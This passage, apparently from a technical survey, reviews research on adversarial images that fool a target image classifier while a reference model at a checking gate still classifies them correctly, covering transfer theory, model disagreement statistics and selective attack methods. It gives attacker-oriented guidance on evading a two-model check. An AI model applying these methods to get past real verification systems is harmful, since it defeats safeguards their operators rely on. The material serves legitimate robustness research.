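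The formula also predicts when attacks will fail to transfer. An attack on the target leaves the reference correct if the two gradients point in different directions, or if the reference's gradient is small. Interpreted with this formula, the experiments suggest that the easiest gate has a complex target and a simple reference, because the target is vulnerable, attacks on it transfer poorly, and those that do transfer have little effect on the reference. A gate with a simple target and a complex reference should be the hardest.

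An attacker with both gradients can also take a step of length ε at right angles to the reference's gradient. To a first approximation, this leaves the reference's loss unchanged and raises the target's loss by up to ε·‖∇ℓ_T‖·sinθ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The step keeps 60 percent of the direct attack's effect on the target when cosθ = 0.8, and 14 percent when cosθ = 0.99.

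The paper acknowledges limits to this account. It relies on a linear approximation, which can fail for large perturbations and strongly curved networks. Alignment measures the damage only in relative terms, because the actual damage also depends on the size of the receiving model's gradient. Gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same kind. In the digit experiment, for example, a complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. The models were also small by present standards.

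The measure of distance also matters. In one experiment, random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, misclassified many digits that had been slightly perturbed to fool other models. Demontis and colleagues found that one tree checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack under a limit on Euclidean length alters almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to change the result of such a check somewhere on every path through a tree. When the researchers repeated the study on Android malware, with an attack that could add only a few features to each program, the forests were much more resistant. A random forest might therefore be a good reference against some forms of attack but not others.

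### Shared adversarial subspaces

The gradient is only the steepest of many directions that raise the loss. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a model on the same image, and how many of those also fool a second model. The more of these directions there are, the more likely two models are to share some.

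Their method relies on a geometric argument. Suppose a perturbation succeeds if it raises the loss by at least a fraction α of what a step of equal length along the gradient would achieve. A successful perturbation then has a cosine of at least α with the gradient. The squares of these cosines sum to at most 1 for perpendicular directions, so at most 1/α² of them can succeed. If a fifth of the maximum increase is enough, up to 25 perpendicular directions can succeed. A larger perturbation budget or a smaller margin lowers the fraction needed, which allows more directions to succeed.

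Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to two pairs of networks trained on the MNIST digits. One pair was fully connected, an older design in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. The averages per image were:

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Of these, directions that also fool the second network |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully connected** | 44.28 | 24.87 |
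| **CNNs** | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The figure of about 25 dimensions comes from the pair of fully connected networks and a Euclidean budget of 5, but later papers often repeat it as if it described adversarial examples in general. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, that budget changes every pixel by about 46 levels out of 255. For the CNNs, the shared space had little more than two dimensions.

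The table also shows that about 19 of 44 directions in the fully connected pair, and about 13 of 15 in the CNN pair, fooled the source network but not the second. Two models can share a large subspace of adversarial directions and still have a large one they don't share. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to explain transfer and did not pursue these selective directions, but they are the useful ones for an attacker who wants to fool one model and not the other.

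A second set of measurements found that, along most of the directions tested, the boundaries of two models were closer to each other than to the image. In an adversarial direction, the boundary of an undefended neural network was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. The gap was 0.63 if the second network had undergone adversarial training. A perturbation of length 5 goes past both boundaries, which explains why it transfers. An attacker who wants to fool only the first network could stop between the boundaries if the second is farther from the image. However, the gap is narrow, and the adversarial training methods of 2017 were weaker than later ones.

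Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether vulnerable models must share their weaknesses. They studied a perturbation computed from the data alone, which shifts an input along the difference between the average images of two classes. They proved that under certain conditions this shift also fools models that process the pixels nonlinearly. In a test with handwritten 3s and 7s, a shift of length 4 reduced the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2 to 39 percent and that of a CNN from 99.9 to 76 percent. Since the linear model got 61 percent of the shifted images wrong and the CNN got 24 percent wrong, at least 37 percent of the images fooled only the linear model.

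Their counterexample to universal transfer used a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. Both learned to tell 3s from 7s with over 98 percent accuracy, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, allowing negative values. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Their product revealed the label, but no weighted sum of them did, so only the quadratic model could use the signal. After training on these images, both models were still easy to fool, the linear one by an ordinary gradient attack and the quadratic one by changes to the signs of the two pixels. Neither attack worked on the other model.

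The signal is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues did not determine whether any real image dataset has a similar property. The experiment does show that two accurate and fragile models can have entirely separate weaknesses.

Cox and Bunzel think that mapping the subspaces of real networks completely is probably infeasible. They suggest estimating the overlap through centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Most CNN designs score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other. Cox and Bunzel propose thresholds of about 0.55 for a similar model and 0.35 for a dissimilar one, but they ran no experiments to test the proposal.

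### Predictive but fragile features

Counting directions does not explain why independently trained models should share any. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the overlap to the training data. In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale f so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

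E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

E[ min_δ y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but a small change to the image can make the feature indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards any predictive feature, so a network learns fragile patterns that people cannot see along with shapes such as ears and tails. Two networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns, so a perturbation that flips one of these patterns fools both.

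The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes. The researchers altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it some other class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog that the network now took for a cat went into the new training set as a cat. To a person, the labels looked wrong. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes:

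| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Original images and labels** | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| **Altered images, new class chosen at random** | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| **Altered images, new class fixed by the old one** | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 percent accuracy. The last row shows the stricter test. With random classes, a little of the accuracy might come from visible features that the perturbation had nudged towards the new label, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. When a fixed rule relabels every dog as a cat, the visible features of a dog predict "cat" in training and so mislead the network on ordinary photographs, but it still classified 43.7 percent of them correctly.

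Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is consistent with the idea that transfer depends on models learning the same fragile features, though the evidence is only a correlation across five architectures.

The theory allows two ways for an image to fool one model but not another. The models may rely on different fragile features, as the linear and quadratic models did with the centre pixels. An attack can also exploit no predictive feature at all. Ilyas and colleagues report an experiment in which Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that would not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. They accept that such perturbations arise in some other way, and claim only that fragile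 features are one sufficient source of adversarial examples. An attacker at a gate may well be using perturbations that their theory does not explain.

### Interference between features

Two papers from 2025 look for the missing mechanism inside the network. Both start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A ResNet-18, for instance, computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers. The directions that stand for different features then cannot all be perpendicular, and activating one feature also partly activates others. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, of length 1, the network reads feature j as

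a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i·v_j), summed over all i other than j

On ordinary images most features are absent, so the total interference between features stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose interference adds up in the same direction.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units and varied how often each feature occurred. Vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, apart from one dip, and adversarial training reduced both. They also reinterpret the mislabelled-image experiment. They argue that a network can learn from the altered images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, rather than because the data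 contain a separate class of fragile features.

Their evidence on real networks is indirect, because they could not change the amount of superposition in a ResNet18 and could only compare robust and standard versions through a proxy measurement. They ran no transfer tests, but one result still bears on transfer. In the last stage of the ResNet18, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, while FGSM images activated almost the same number as ordinary images. If an iterated attack like PGD depends more on the interference pattern of one particular network, that would help explain why it often transfers less well than a single-step attack like FGSM.

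In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested transfer directly on an artificial task. Each input contained separate evidence for every class, and the correct class was the one with the most evidence. A small network had to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. They could compute the best possible perturbation from the network's feature directions and check that a perturbation had not changed the correct answer. PGD found perturbations almost identical to the computed ones, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random perturbations.

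Whether an adversarial image transferred from one network to another depended on how each had arranged its features. As the networks' arrangements became more similar, the transfer rate rose from 5 to 98 percent. Correlations in the training data constrain the arrangement, which explains why networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

This account predicts selective examples more clearly than the feature account. Two networks can detect the same features but pack them differently, and an attack built on one network's interference then does little to the other. At the 5 percent end of the range, nearly every successful attack was selective. Stevinson and colleagues also found the expected structure in attacks on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections, but the range from 5 to 98 percent comes from the artificial task. They describe superposition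 as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and think their mechanism complements the earlier explanations.

### What robust models share

Robust models are a harder test of these accounts. If transfer came only from fragile features, a reference that had learned to ignore them should resist attacks made on a standard target. Awad and colleagues report matrices that broadly fit this prediction, but they attribute the strong transfer between robust models to shared robust features, which seems contradictory because robust features are the ones that survive an attack.

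Ilyas and colleagues define a robust feature relative to the permitted perturbations, which removes most of the contradiction. A feature can be robust at 2/255, the limit Awad and colleagues used in training, and fragile at 16/255, the limit for their attack. Training removes the features that break at 2/255, so robust models have fewer features left to use and are more likely to rely on the same ones.

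*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measures this overlap more directly by comparing two classifiers' sensitivity to adversarial changes. The similarity was close to zero between two standard classifiers and between a standard and a robust one. It was consistently positive between robust classifiers, even across architectures. Plain PGD attacks transferred in the same pattern, and between robust models they did about as well as an attack designed to transfer. The paper concludes that training for robustness can align the weaknesses of different models.

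A similarity near zero corresponds to a cosθ near zero in the linear example, where an attack on the target barely affects the reference. The comparison is loose because the paper's similarity score is a different quantity from cosθ. Still, it agrees with the transfer results. Both suggest that fooling only the target should be hardest when both models are robust, and easier when the target is standard and the reference is robust.

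Studies disagree about how well adversarial images transfer between a robust target and a standard reference. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer, whereas Awad and colleagues found strong transfer. The choice of attack may explain the difference, because Awad and colleagues used MIG, which works across architectures far better than the plain PGD used in the 2026 paper. If so, an attacker who wants the reference to stay correct would do better with PGD.

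## What a difference in accuracy reveals about disagreement

Two image classifiers usually disagree on some photographs before anyone alters a pixel. An attacker may know nothing about two models except how accurate each one is on a set of test images. Let n be the number of test images, b the number that only the reference model gets right, and c the number that only the target model gets right. The images that both models get right count equally towards both accuracies and cancel out in the subtraction, so

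accuracy gap = (b − c) / n

instability = (b + c) / n

If b and c are equal, the gap is zero however often the models disagree.

Hao and colleagues counted these disagreements for three networks and their 8-bit copies. Here the original network is the reference and the copy is the target. Accuracy, gap and instability are in percent.

| Network | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Only original right (b) | Only copy right (c) | Gap | Instability |
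|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet50** | 72.1 | 70.1 | 1,510 | 925 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| **MobileNet** | 69.1 | 67.4 | 1,199 | 677 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| **DenseNet121** | 73.5 | 71.0 | 1,567 | 816 | 2.5 | 7.9 |

The researchers do not give n with these counts, but they had 50,000 images and used 20,000 for training, which leaves 30,000. The three rounded instabilities confirm this, because all three are possible only if n is between 29,975 and 30,016. For ResNet50, the gap is therefore 585/30,000, or just under 2 percent, and the instability is 2,435/30,000, about four times as large.

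At a two-model gate, b is the more useful number because the images it counts already meet both label conditions. They make up 5.0 percent of the test images for ResNet50, 4.0 percent for MobileNet and 5.2 percent for DenseNet121. If the copy were the reference, c would be the relevant count, and the shares would be 3.1, 2.3 and 2.7 percent.

Disagreement can also grow while accuracy stays the same. Hao and colleagues trained the 8-bit copies for two passes over the data and found that further passes increased disagreement with the originals without improving the copies' accuracy.

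### The limits that two accuracies set

Let p_R and p_T be the accuracies of the reference and the target, and a the share of images that both get right. Then instability equals p_R + p_T − 2a. The overlap a cannot exceed the smaller accuracy, and it cannot be less than p_R + p_T − 1, or less than zero. This gives

|p_R − p_T| ≤ instability ≤ min(p_R + p_T, 2 − p_R − p_T)

The instability between ResNet50 and its copy must lie between 2.0 and 57.8 percent. It would be lowest if the original were right on every image that the copy got right, and highest if the two were never wrong on the same image. The share of images that only the original gets right must lie between 2.0 and 29.9 percent. Very accurate models can disagree on far fewer images, at most 2 percent for two models with 99 percent accuracy.

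*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a measure that places the observed disagreement on a scale from the smallest to the largest possible value. On such a scale, the instability of the ResNet50 pair is only 11 percent of the way up. (The survey's own definition of disagreement covers every image with two different labels, including those that both models get wrong in different ways. Instability leaves those out, as a gate does when it requires the reference to be correct.)

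Real pairs of classifiers probably disagree at a rate near the lower limit, because most models find the same images easy or hard. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) reports that all the CNNs tested were right on the same 46.0 percent of ImageNet's validation images and wrong on the same 11.5 percent. Any two of those networks could therefore disagree only on the remaining 42.5 percent.

### Correct predictions lost in an update

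Developers face the same problem when they replace a model with a better one and users find new mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls an image that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. If the old model is the reference and the new one is the target, the negative flip rate is b/n.

Two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights were both 78.3 percent accurate on ImageNet. Yet on 10.4 percent of the images, one network was right and the other wrong, with each being the only correct one on about 5.2 percent. Even replacing AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced negative flips, where the old network was right and the new one was wrong, on 3 percent of images.

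The next table covers four other updates that Yan and colleagues tested on ImageNet. The last two columns follow from the error rates and negative flip rates. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Only old model right | Only new model right | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18 → ResNet-18** | 69.8 | 69.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| **ResNet-18 → ResNet-50** | 69.8 | 74.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 14.2 |
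| **ResNet-18 → DenseNet-161** | 69.8 | 77.1 | 4.0 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| **ResNet-18 → ResNet-18, focal distillation** | 69.8 | 69.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

Focal distillation is a method for reducing negative flips that penalises the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with six times the weight on images that the old network classified correctly. It cut instability by almost two thirds, while the gap in accuracy between the two networks widened slightly, from 0.05 to 0.23 percentage points. Anyone comparing only the accuracies would have concluded that the networks disagreed more than before.

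Yan and colleagues started both networks from the same pretrained weights and trained them on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, but 7.8 percent of images were still negative flips. Averaging many networks helped more. Two separately trained ensembles of 16 ResNet-18 networks had a negative flip rate of only 1.7 percent, although running 16 networks for every image takes a lot of computation.

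Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, study updates that add classes and argue that each new class narrows the margins of the old ones. Their method raises the scores of the new classes during training only, which forces the network to learn wider margins for the old classes. It also trains the network to imitate both the old model and a separately trained new one. In an ImageNet test with ResNet-18, the negative flip rate on the old classes was 9.15 percent after an ordinary update and 6.02 percent with one version of the method. That version's accuracy on the old classes was within 0.1 points of the old model's, yet the two still disagreed on about 12 percent of the images.

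### Error consistency

Instability is hard to compare between pairs, because accurate models have few errors to disagree about. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. It compares the observed disagreement with what two models of the same accuracies would show if their errors were independent:

expected instability = p_R(1 − p_T) + p_T(1 − p_R)

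κ = 1 − instability / expected instability

Geirhos and colleagues write the formula in terms of agreement, which gives the same result. Cohen's kappa (κ) is 1 if both models err on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less.

For ResNet50 and its 8-bit copy, expected instability is 41.1 percent and observed instability is 8.1 percent, so κ is 0.80. The same comparison gives a κ of 0.86 for MobileNet and 0.80 for DenseNet121. For the two ResNet-152 networks of Yan and colleagues, κ is only 0.69. Compression therefore changed the pattern of errors less than retraining did. But the retrained networks had identical accuracies, while the compressed networks did not match their originals, so ranking these pairs by accuracy gap would give the wrong order for how much their errors differ.

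Geirhos and colleagues found high consistency between CNNs with quite different designs. On a set of 160 line drawings, the highest value was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, while consistency between CNNs and people was close to zero.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that such values are imprecise. In their simulations, a 95 percent confidence interval for κ spans about 0.2 even with 400 images, so a value from 160 drawings is a rough estimate. When they reanalysed two well-known benchmarks, many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

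Klein and colleagues also point out that κ does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. A model with 95 percent accuracy and one with 60 percent must disagree on at least 35 percent of images, so κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the weaker model is never right where the stronger one is wrong. When the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of results that one model would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if its remaining results were independent. For the two ResNet-152 networks, that share is 69 percent.

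Networks are not always highly consistent with each other. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found an average κ of only 0.23 between networks on a different set of images, about the same as between two monkeys.

A model's training objective and data seem to affect its disagreement with other models more than its architecture does. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of models of similar accuracy, between 74 and 78 percent on ImageNet. Disagreement was lowest when only the starting weights differed. It rose with changes to the training settings, then the architecture, then the training objective, and was highest for models trained on other data.

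One of those models was ALIGN, which learned from images paired with text. It was 75.5 percent accurate and the ResNet-50 76.5 percent, but combining their outputs gave 83.4 percent. If the combination was right only where at least one model was right, ALIGN alone must have been right on at least 6.9 percent of images and the ResNet-50 alone on at least 7.9 percent. That makes an instability of at least 14.8 percent behind a gap of one point. (The estimate is approximate, because a combination can occasionally be right when both members are wrong.)

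### From classes to individual images

Accuracy for each class tells an attacker more than overall accuracy, because differences in opposite directions no longer cancel out. Suppose a test set has 100 images of each of two classes:

| | Reference | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **Class A** | 90 right | 70 right |
| **Class B** | 70 right | 90 right |

Both models are 80 percent accurate overall, so the overall figures do not guarantee a single disagreement. The class figures guarantee at least 20 in each class. In class A, between 20 and 30 images must be right for the reference and wrong for the target, compared with between 0 and 10 in class B. An attacker who needs the target to fail should start with a photograph from class A. In general, with b_k and c_k as the counts within class k,

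instability ≥ (1/n) · Σ |b_k − c_k|

In practice, disagreements cluster by class. Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, examined 466 pairs of ImageNet models. Even a model up to 20 points less accurate than its partner was right on about 2 percent of images that the partner got wrong. These images came disproportionately from a few classes with related meanings, especially when the accuracy gap was large.

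Accuracy by class is more useful for some pairs of models than for others. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a version of CLIP did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature. They suspect this is because the two models had different training data. Models that differed only in architecture did not specialise by class in this way.

An attacker can't tell from either kind of accuracy which photographs the target gets wrong. In the example, the table would be the same whichever photographs they were, and an attacker who picks an unaltered photograph from class A at random will still fail 70 to 80 percent of the time. To find the misclassified photographs, the attacker has to measure something about each one, such as its margin.

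Several studies of compression suggest that the margin helps predict which images networks will disagree on. Pruning removes a network's less important weights, and *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree are also harder for people to classify. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) found that label changes after compression were concentrated near the original network's decision boundary for a small CNN on CIFAR-10.

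However, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested several ways of converting networks to 8 bits and found that the margin predicted which labels would change only when the conversion preserved accuracy. Chance also affects which labels change. A converter uses a sample of data to choose the scale of its 8-bit numbers, and for a vision transformer called DeiT, drawing a different sample undid 46 percent of the label changes. An attacker who knew the network and the conversion method could still be wrong about many individual images. Yan and colleagues likewise found that negative flips had fairly high uncertainty, but that uncertainty did not clearly separate them from other images. A small margin therefore narrows the search, but the attacker still has to run both models to confirm a disagreement.

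### Accuracy on clean images and robustness

A model's accuracy on unaltered images depends only on which side of its decision boundary each image lies. Its robustness also depends on how far each image is from the boundary. Suppose one model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, each at a distance of 1 from its boundary, and another classifies only 80 correctly, each at a distance of 4. Perturbations of length 2 can fool the first model on all 95 images it classified correctly, but can't fool the second on any of its 80.

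In transfer experiments by Awad and colleagues, robust models were less accurate than standard ones on clean images but more accurate on adversarial images made using standard models. Robust training also helps against direct attacks. In tests by Hao and colleagues, PGD almost always fooled an ordinary 8-bit ResNet50, while an 8-bit copy of a robust ResNet50 remained 22.6 percent accurate under the attack.

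An updated model can therefore lose robustness, as well as accuracy, on particular images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts the two losses separately, and calls an image a robustness negative flip if the old model withstood an attack on it but the new one does not. The arithmetic of b and c applies here too, so two models that withstand attacks on the same share of images may do so on different images.

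At a gate, the effect of a robust model's lower clean accuracy depends on whether it is the target or the reference. The standard models of Awad and colleagues averaged 78.3 percent on clean images and the robust ones 64.3 percent, so a robust target and a standard reference would have a gap of 14 points. The reference would then be right and the target wrong on at least 14 percent of photographs, which would meet both label conditions unaltered, even though the target is harder to fool with a perturbation. With a standard target and a robust reference, between zero and 21.7 percent of photographs would meet both conditions. The attacker will usually have to alter a photograph, and would naturally start with one of the 64.3 percent that the robust reference already classifies correctly.

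## Attacks optimised on both models at once

An attacker who has the weights of both models does not have to hope that an adversarial example fails to transfer, because the attack can take both losses into account. Most attacks of this kind minimise a single objective with three parts:

J(x') = distance(x, x') + a·L_R(x', y) − b·L_T(x', y)

Here L_T and L_R are the losses of the target and the reference, and a and b are weights the attacker chooses. The first term keeps the change small. An attack with a fixed perturbation budget can leave it out and clip the pixels after each step, as PGD does.

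The ratio of the weights matters most when the models are alike. Without the distance term, a small step moves the image along b·g_T − a·g_R, where g_T and g_R are the two input gradients. If the gradients are equally long and the cosine of the angle between them is positive, the step raises the target's loss and lowers the reference's only when

cosθ < a/b < 1/cosθ

With cosθ = 0.8, any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 works, but with cosθ = 0.99, the ratio must be between 0.99 and 1.01. Both losses rise if the ratio is below the range and fall if it is above. The gradients change as the image changes, so fixed weights that work at the first step may not work at later ones.

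### Friend-safe examples

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Friend-safe evasion attack*, call an adversarial example friend-safe if a friendly classifier still recognises it correctly. The friendly classifier is the reference, and the enemy classifier is the target. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, give the loss for a later face-recognition version of the attack as the sum of three terms, one each for the friend, the enemy and image distortion. The optimiser minimises this sum to find an image close to the original that the friend classifies correctly and the enemy does not.

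The group's first paper on the idea, *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network*, reports tests on the MNIST digits. In every test, the attack fooled the enemy classifier while the friend classifier labelled the image correctly. The distortion was 2.18 when the attack aimed for one chosen wrong label and 1.53 when any wrong label would do. The paper suggests using such images on a battlefield where friendly and hostile machines see the same objects, or as a covert channel.

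Faces were harder to attack this way than digits. *Face Friend-Safe Adversarial Example on Face Recognition System* (2019) reports an attack on the FaceNet recognition system that fooled the enemy model on 92.2 percent of images and left the friend model correct on 91.4 percent. If both figures cover the same images, the attack achieved both results on between 83.6 and 91.4 percent of them. *One-Pixel Adversarial Example that is Safe for Friendly Deep Neural Networks* applies the same idea to CIFAR-10 with an attack limited to changing one pixel.

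### Every combination of four networks

Khan and colleagues tested how far an attacker can control several networks at once. They trained five CNNs on MNIST with the same architecture, data and training procedure, so that the networks differed only in their random initial weights. Each reached at least 95 percent accuracy, which is modest for MNIST. The attack assigns a label to every network and minimises a squared error over all of them:

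J(x') = Σ ‖p_i(x') − e_i‖², summed over the networks i

The vector p_i contains network i's ten probabilities, and e_i has a 1 for the assigned label and 0 everywhere else. If a network's assigned label is "0" but it gives 0.7 to "0" and 0.3 to "9", it adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 to the sum.

Khan and colleagues minimised this objective with a modified Carlini-Wagner attack. They also ran an iterated version of FGSM with cross-entropy in place of the squared error. All the test images were handwritten zeros. In the first experiment, the attacks aimed to make one network output a randomly chosen wrong label while a second still output "0". Iterated FGSM succeeded on all 25 images, and the Carlini-Wagner version succeeded on most of them but took longer.

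The second experiment used four networks, which have 15 non-empty subsets. For each subset, the attack had to make the networks in it classify the image as "9" while the others still classified it as "0". Both methods succeeded for every subset on all 25 images. Iterated FGSM also succeeded for every subset when the target for each fooled network was its own randomly chosen wrong label.

Khan and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that the networks do not "think alike", but it is less surprising given how few conditions the attacker has to meet. For a network to give its assigned label, that label's score must beat nine others, so four networks impose at most 36 conditions, and the attacker can change 784 pixels. Close to the image, where the networks are nearly linear, some perturbation will meet all the conditions as long as none of the relevant gradients is a linear combination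 of the others. This would usually be true even of very similar networks. Their similarity affects the size of the perturbation far more than whether one exists.

On average, attacks that fooled more of the four networks made smaller changes to the image. Khan and colleagues had expected the opposite, since the smallest sufficient perturbation cannot shrink when an attacker adds conditions. They suggest that their search did not find the smallest perturbations, and that having to protect some networks may have kept more of the original image intact. The second suggestion fits the results poorly, because the attacks that protected the most networks tended to make the largest changes.

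Their expectation may also have been wrong. Every run required each of the four networks to be either fooled or protected, so the number of conditions stayed the same however many were fooled. An attack on one network has to cancel its effect on the other three, which requires extra distance, as the formula for two linear classifiers shows, whereas an attack on all four can follow directions that the networks share.

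Khan and colleagues also got a surprising result when they showed the images from the two-network experiment to a third network not used in the attack. Its average confidence in the correct label was 0.778, compared with 0.843 for images from an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on one network. The selective images therefore lowered the third network's confidence more, although they were meant to affect only one network. The researchers again suspect that an imperfect search is the cause, but with 25 images, the gap could also be chance.

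The experiment shows that selective examples can exist for networks that differ only in their initial weights, but MNIST is an easy dataset and all the reported images came from one class. The attacker also had full access to every network whose output it had to control.

### When the reference is out of reach

In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Renzhi Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) moved to larger networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then removed the attacker's access step by step. Their objective adds the losses of the models to fool and subtracts those of the models to protect, with a weight for each. They maximised it with iterated FGSM and a budget of 32/255, twice the limit in most transfer tests.

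The next table shows how often attacks meant to fool ResNet-50 but not VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 anyway. In every row, at least 95.5 percent of the attacks fooled ResNet-50.

| Model of the reference used in the attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| **None (ordinary attack)** | 74.8 | 50.3 |
| **VGG-16 itself** | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| **Retrained VGG-16** | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| **VGG-11 and VGG-19** | 20.0 | 32.9 |
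| **VGG-19** | 30.7 | 37.7 |
| **VGG-11** | 41.8 | 39.9 |

When the attacker had full access to both networks, the selective share on CIFAR-10 rose from about 25 percent to more than 98 percent, if both success rates cover the same images. On ImageNet, an attacker with only VGG-11 and VGG-19 as surrogates would reach about 67 percent, compared with about 50 percent for one who ignored the reference model.

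The row for the retrained VGG-16 probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. To make this surrogate, the researchers reset the model's last layer and trained it for another 100 passes through the data. The surrogate therefore seems to have started with the reference's own weights in all the earlier layers, which an attacker without access to the reference would not have. The rows for VGG-11 and VGG-19 are a better guide to how much protection the attacker loses. Using two surrogates together worked better than using either alone.

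Renzhi Wang and colleagues also fooled adversarially trained networks without fooling standard ones of the same architecture. With full access, the attack almost always worked. The exception was the robust VGG-16 on ImageNet, where the success rate fell from 97.3 to 73.0 percent when the attack also had to avoid fooling the standard version. The budget of 32/255 is large enough to overwhelm most adversarial training, so the result is weak evidence about smaller changes. They did not report results for fooling a standard network without fooling a robust one.

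Their last setting gives the attacker neither model's weights, but lets the attacker submit images to both models and see the answers. The method has four steps:

1. Make many adversarial examples on a third network, here ResNet-50.
2. Submit each one to both models and record which of the four possible outcomes it produces.
3. Train a small network to predict the outcome from the perturbation alone.
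4. For a new image, make a perturbation on ResNet-50, then alter it with a second attack until the small network predicts "only the target wrong".

The small networks, one for each class, correctly predicted the outcome for 91 to 92 percent of unseen perturbations, so a perturbation contains detectable signs of which models it will fool.

The target was DenseNet-121 and the reference was VGG-16. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the ordinary attack fooled the target on 80.8 percent of images and the reference on 79.3 percent. The new method fooled the target on 52.9 percent and the reference on 14.6 percent. At least 38 percent of the new method's images therefore fooled only the target, compared with at most 21 percent of the ordinary attack's. On the ten ImageNet classes tested, the new method fooled the target on 50.8 percent of images and the reference on 20.4 percent, so at least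 30 percent fooled only the target.

To train the small networks, the attacker must first query the models many times and see each model's answer separately. A gate that reports only "pass" or "fail" would not show these answers.

### One image, several questions

The two models at a gate usually predict the same attribute, but *Attack Some while Protecting Others* (Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that predict different attributes from one picture, such as a person's age and gender. Someone might want to hide one attribute from a company's software while leaving another readable, or to falsify one without making the predicted value of another implausible, which would reveal the change.

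For linear classifiers, they find the best perturbation by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear conditions. With a cap on each pixel, the problem is to find the smallest t for which

−t ≤ δ_i ≤ t for every pixel i

every attacked classifier's score crosses its boundary

every protected classifier's score stays on the correct side

Suppose the target's score is the sum of two pixels and must fall by 2, while the reference's score is the first pixel alone and may fall by at most 0.5. If we ignore the limit on the reference, the smallest change lowers both pixels by 1, so t, the largest change to any pixel, is 1. The limit allows the first pixel to fall by only 0.5, so the second must fall by 1.5 and t rises to 1.5. The same program works for any number of linear classifiers.

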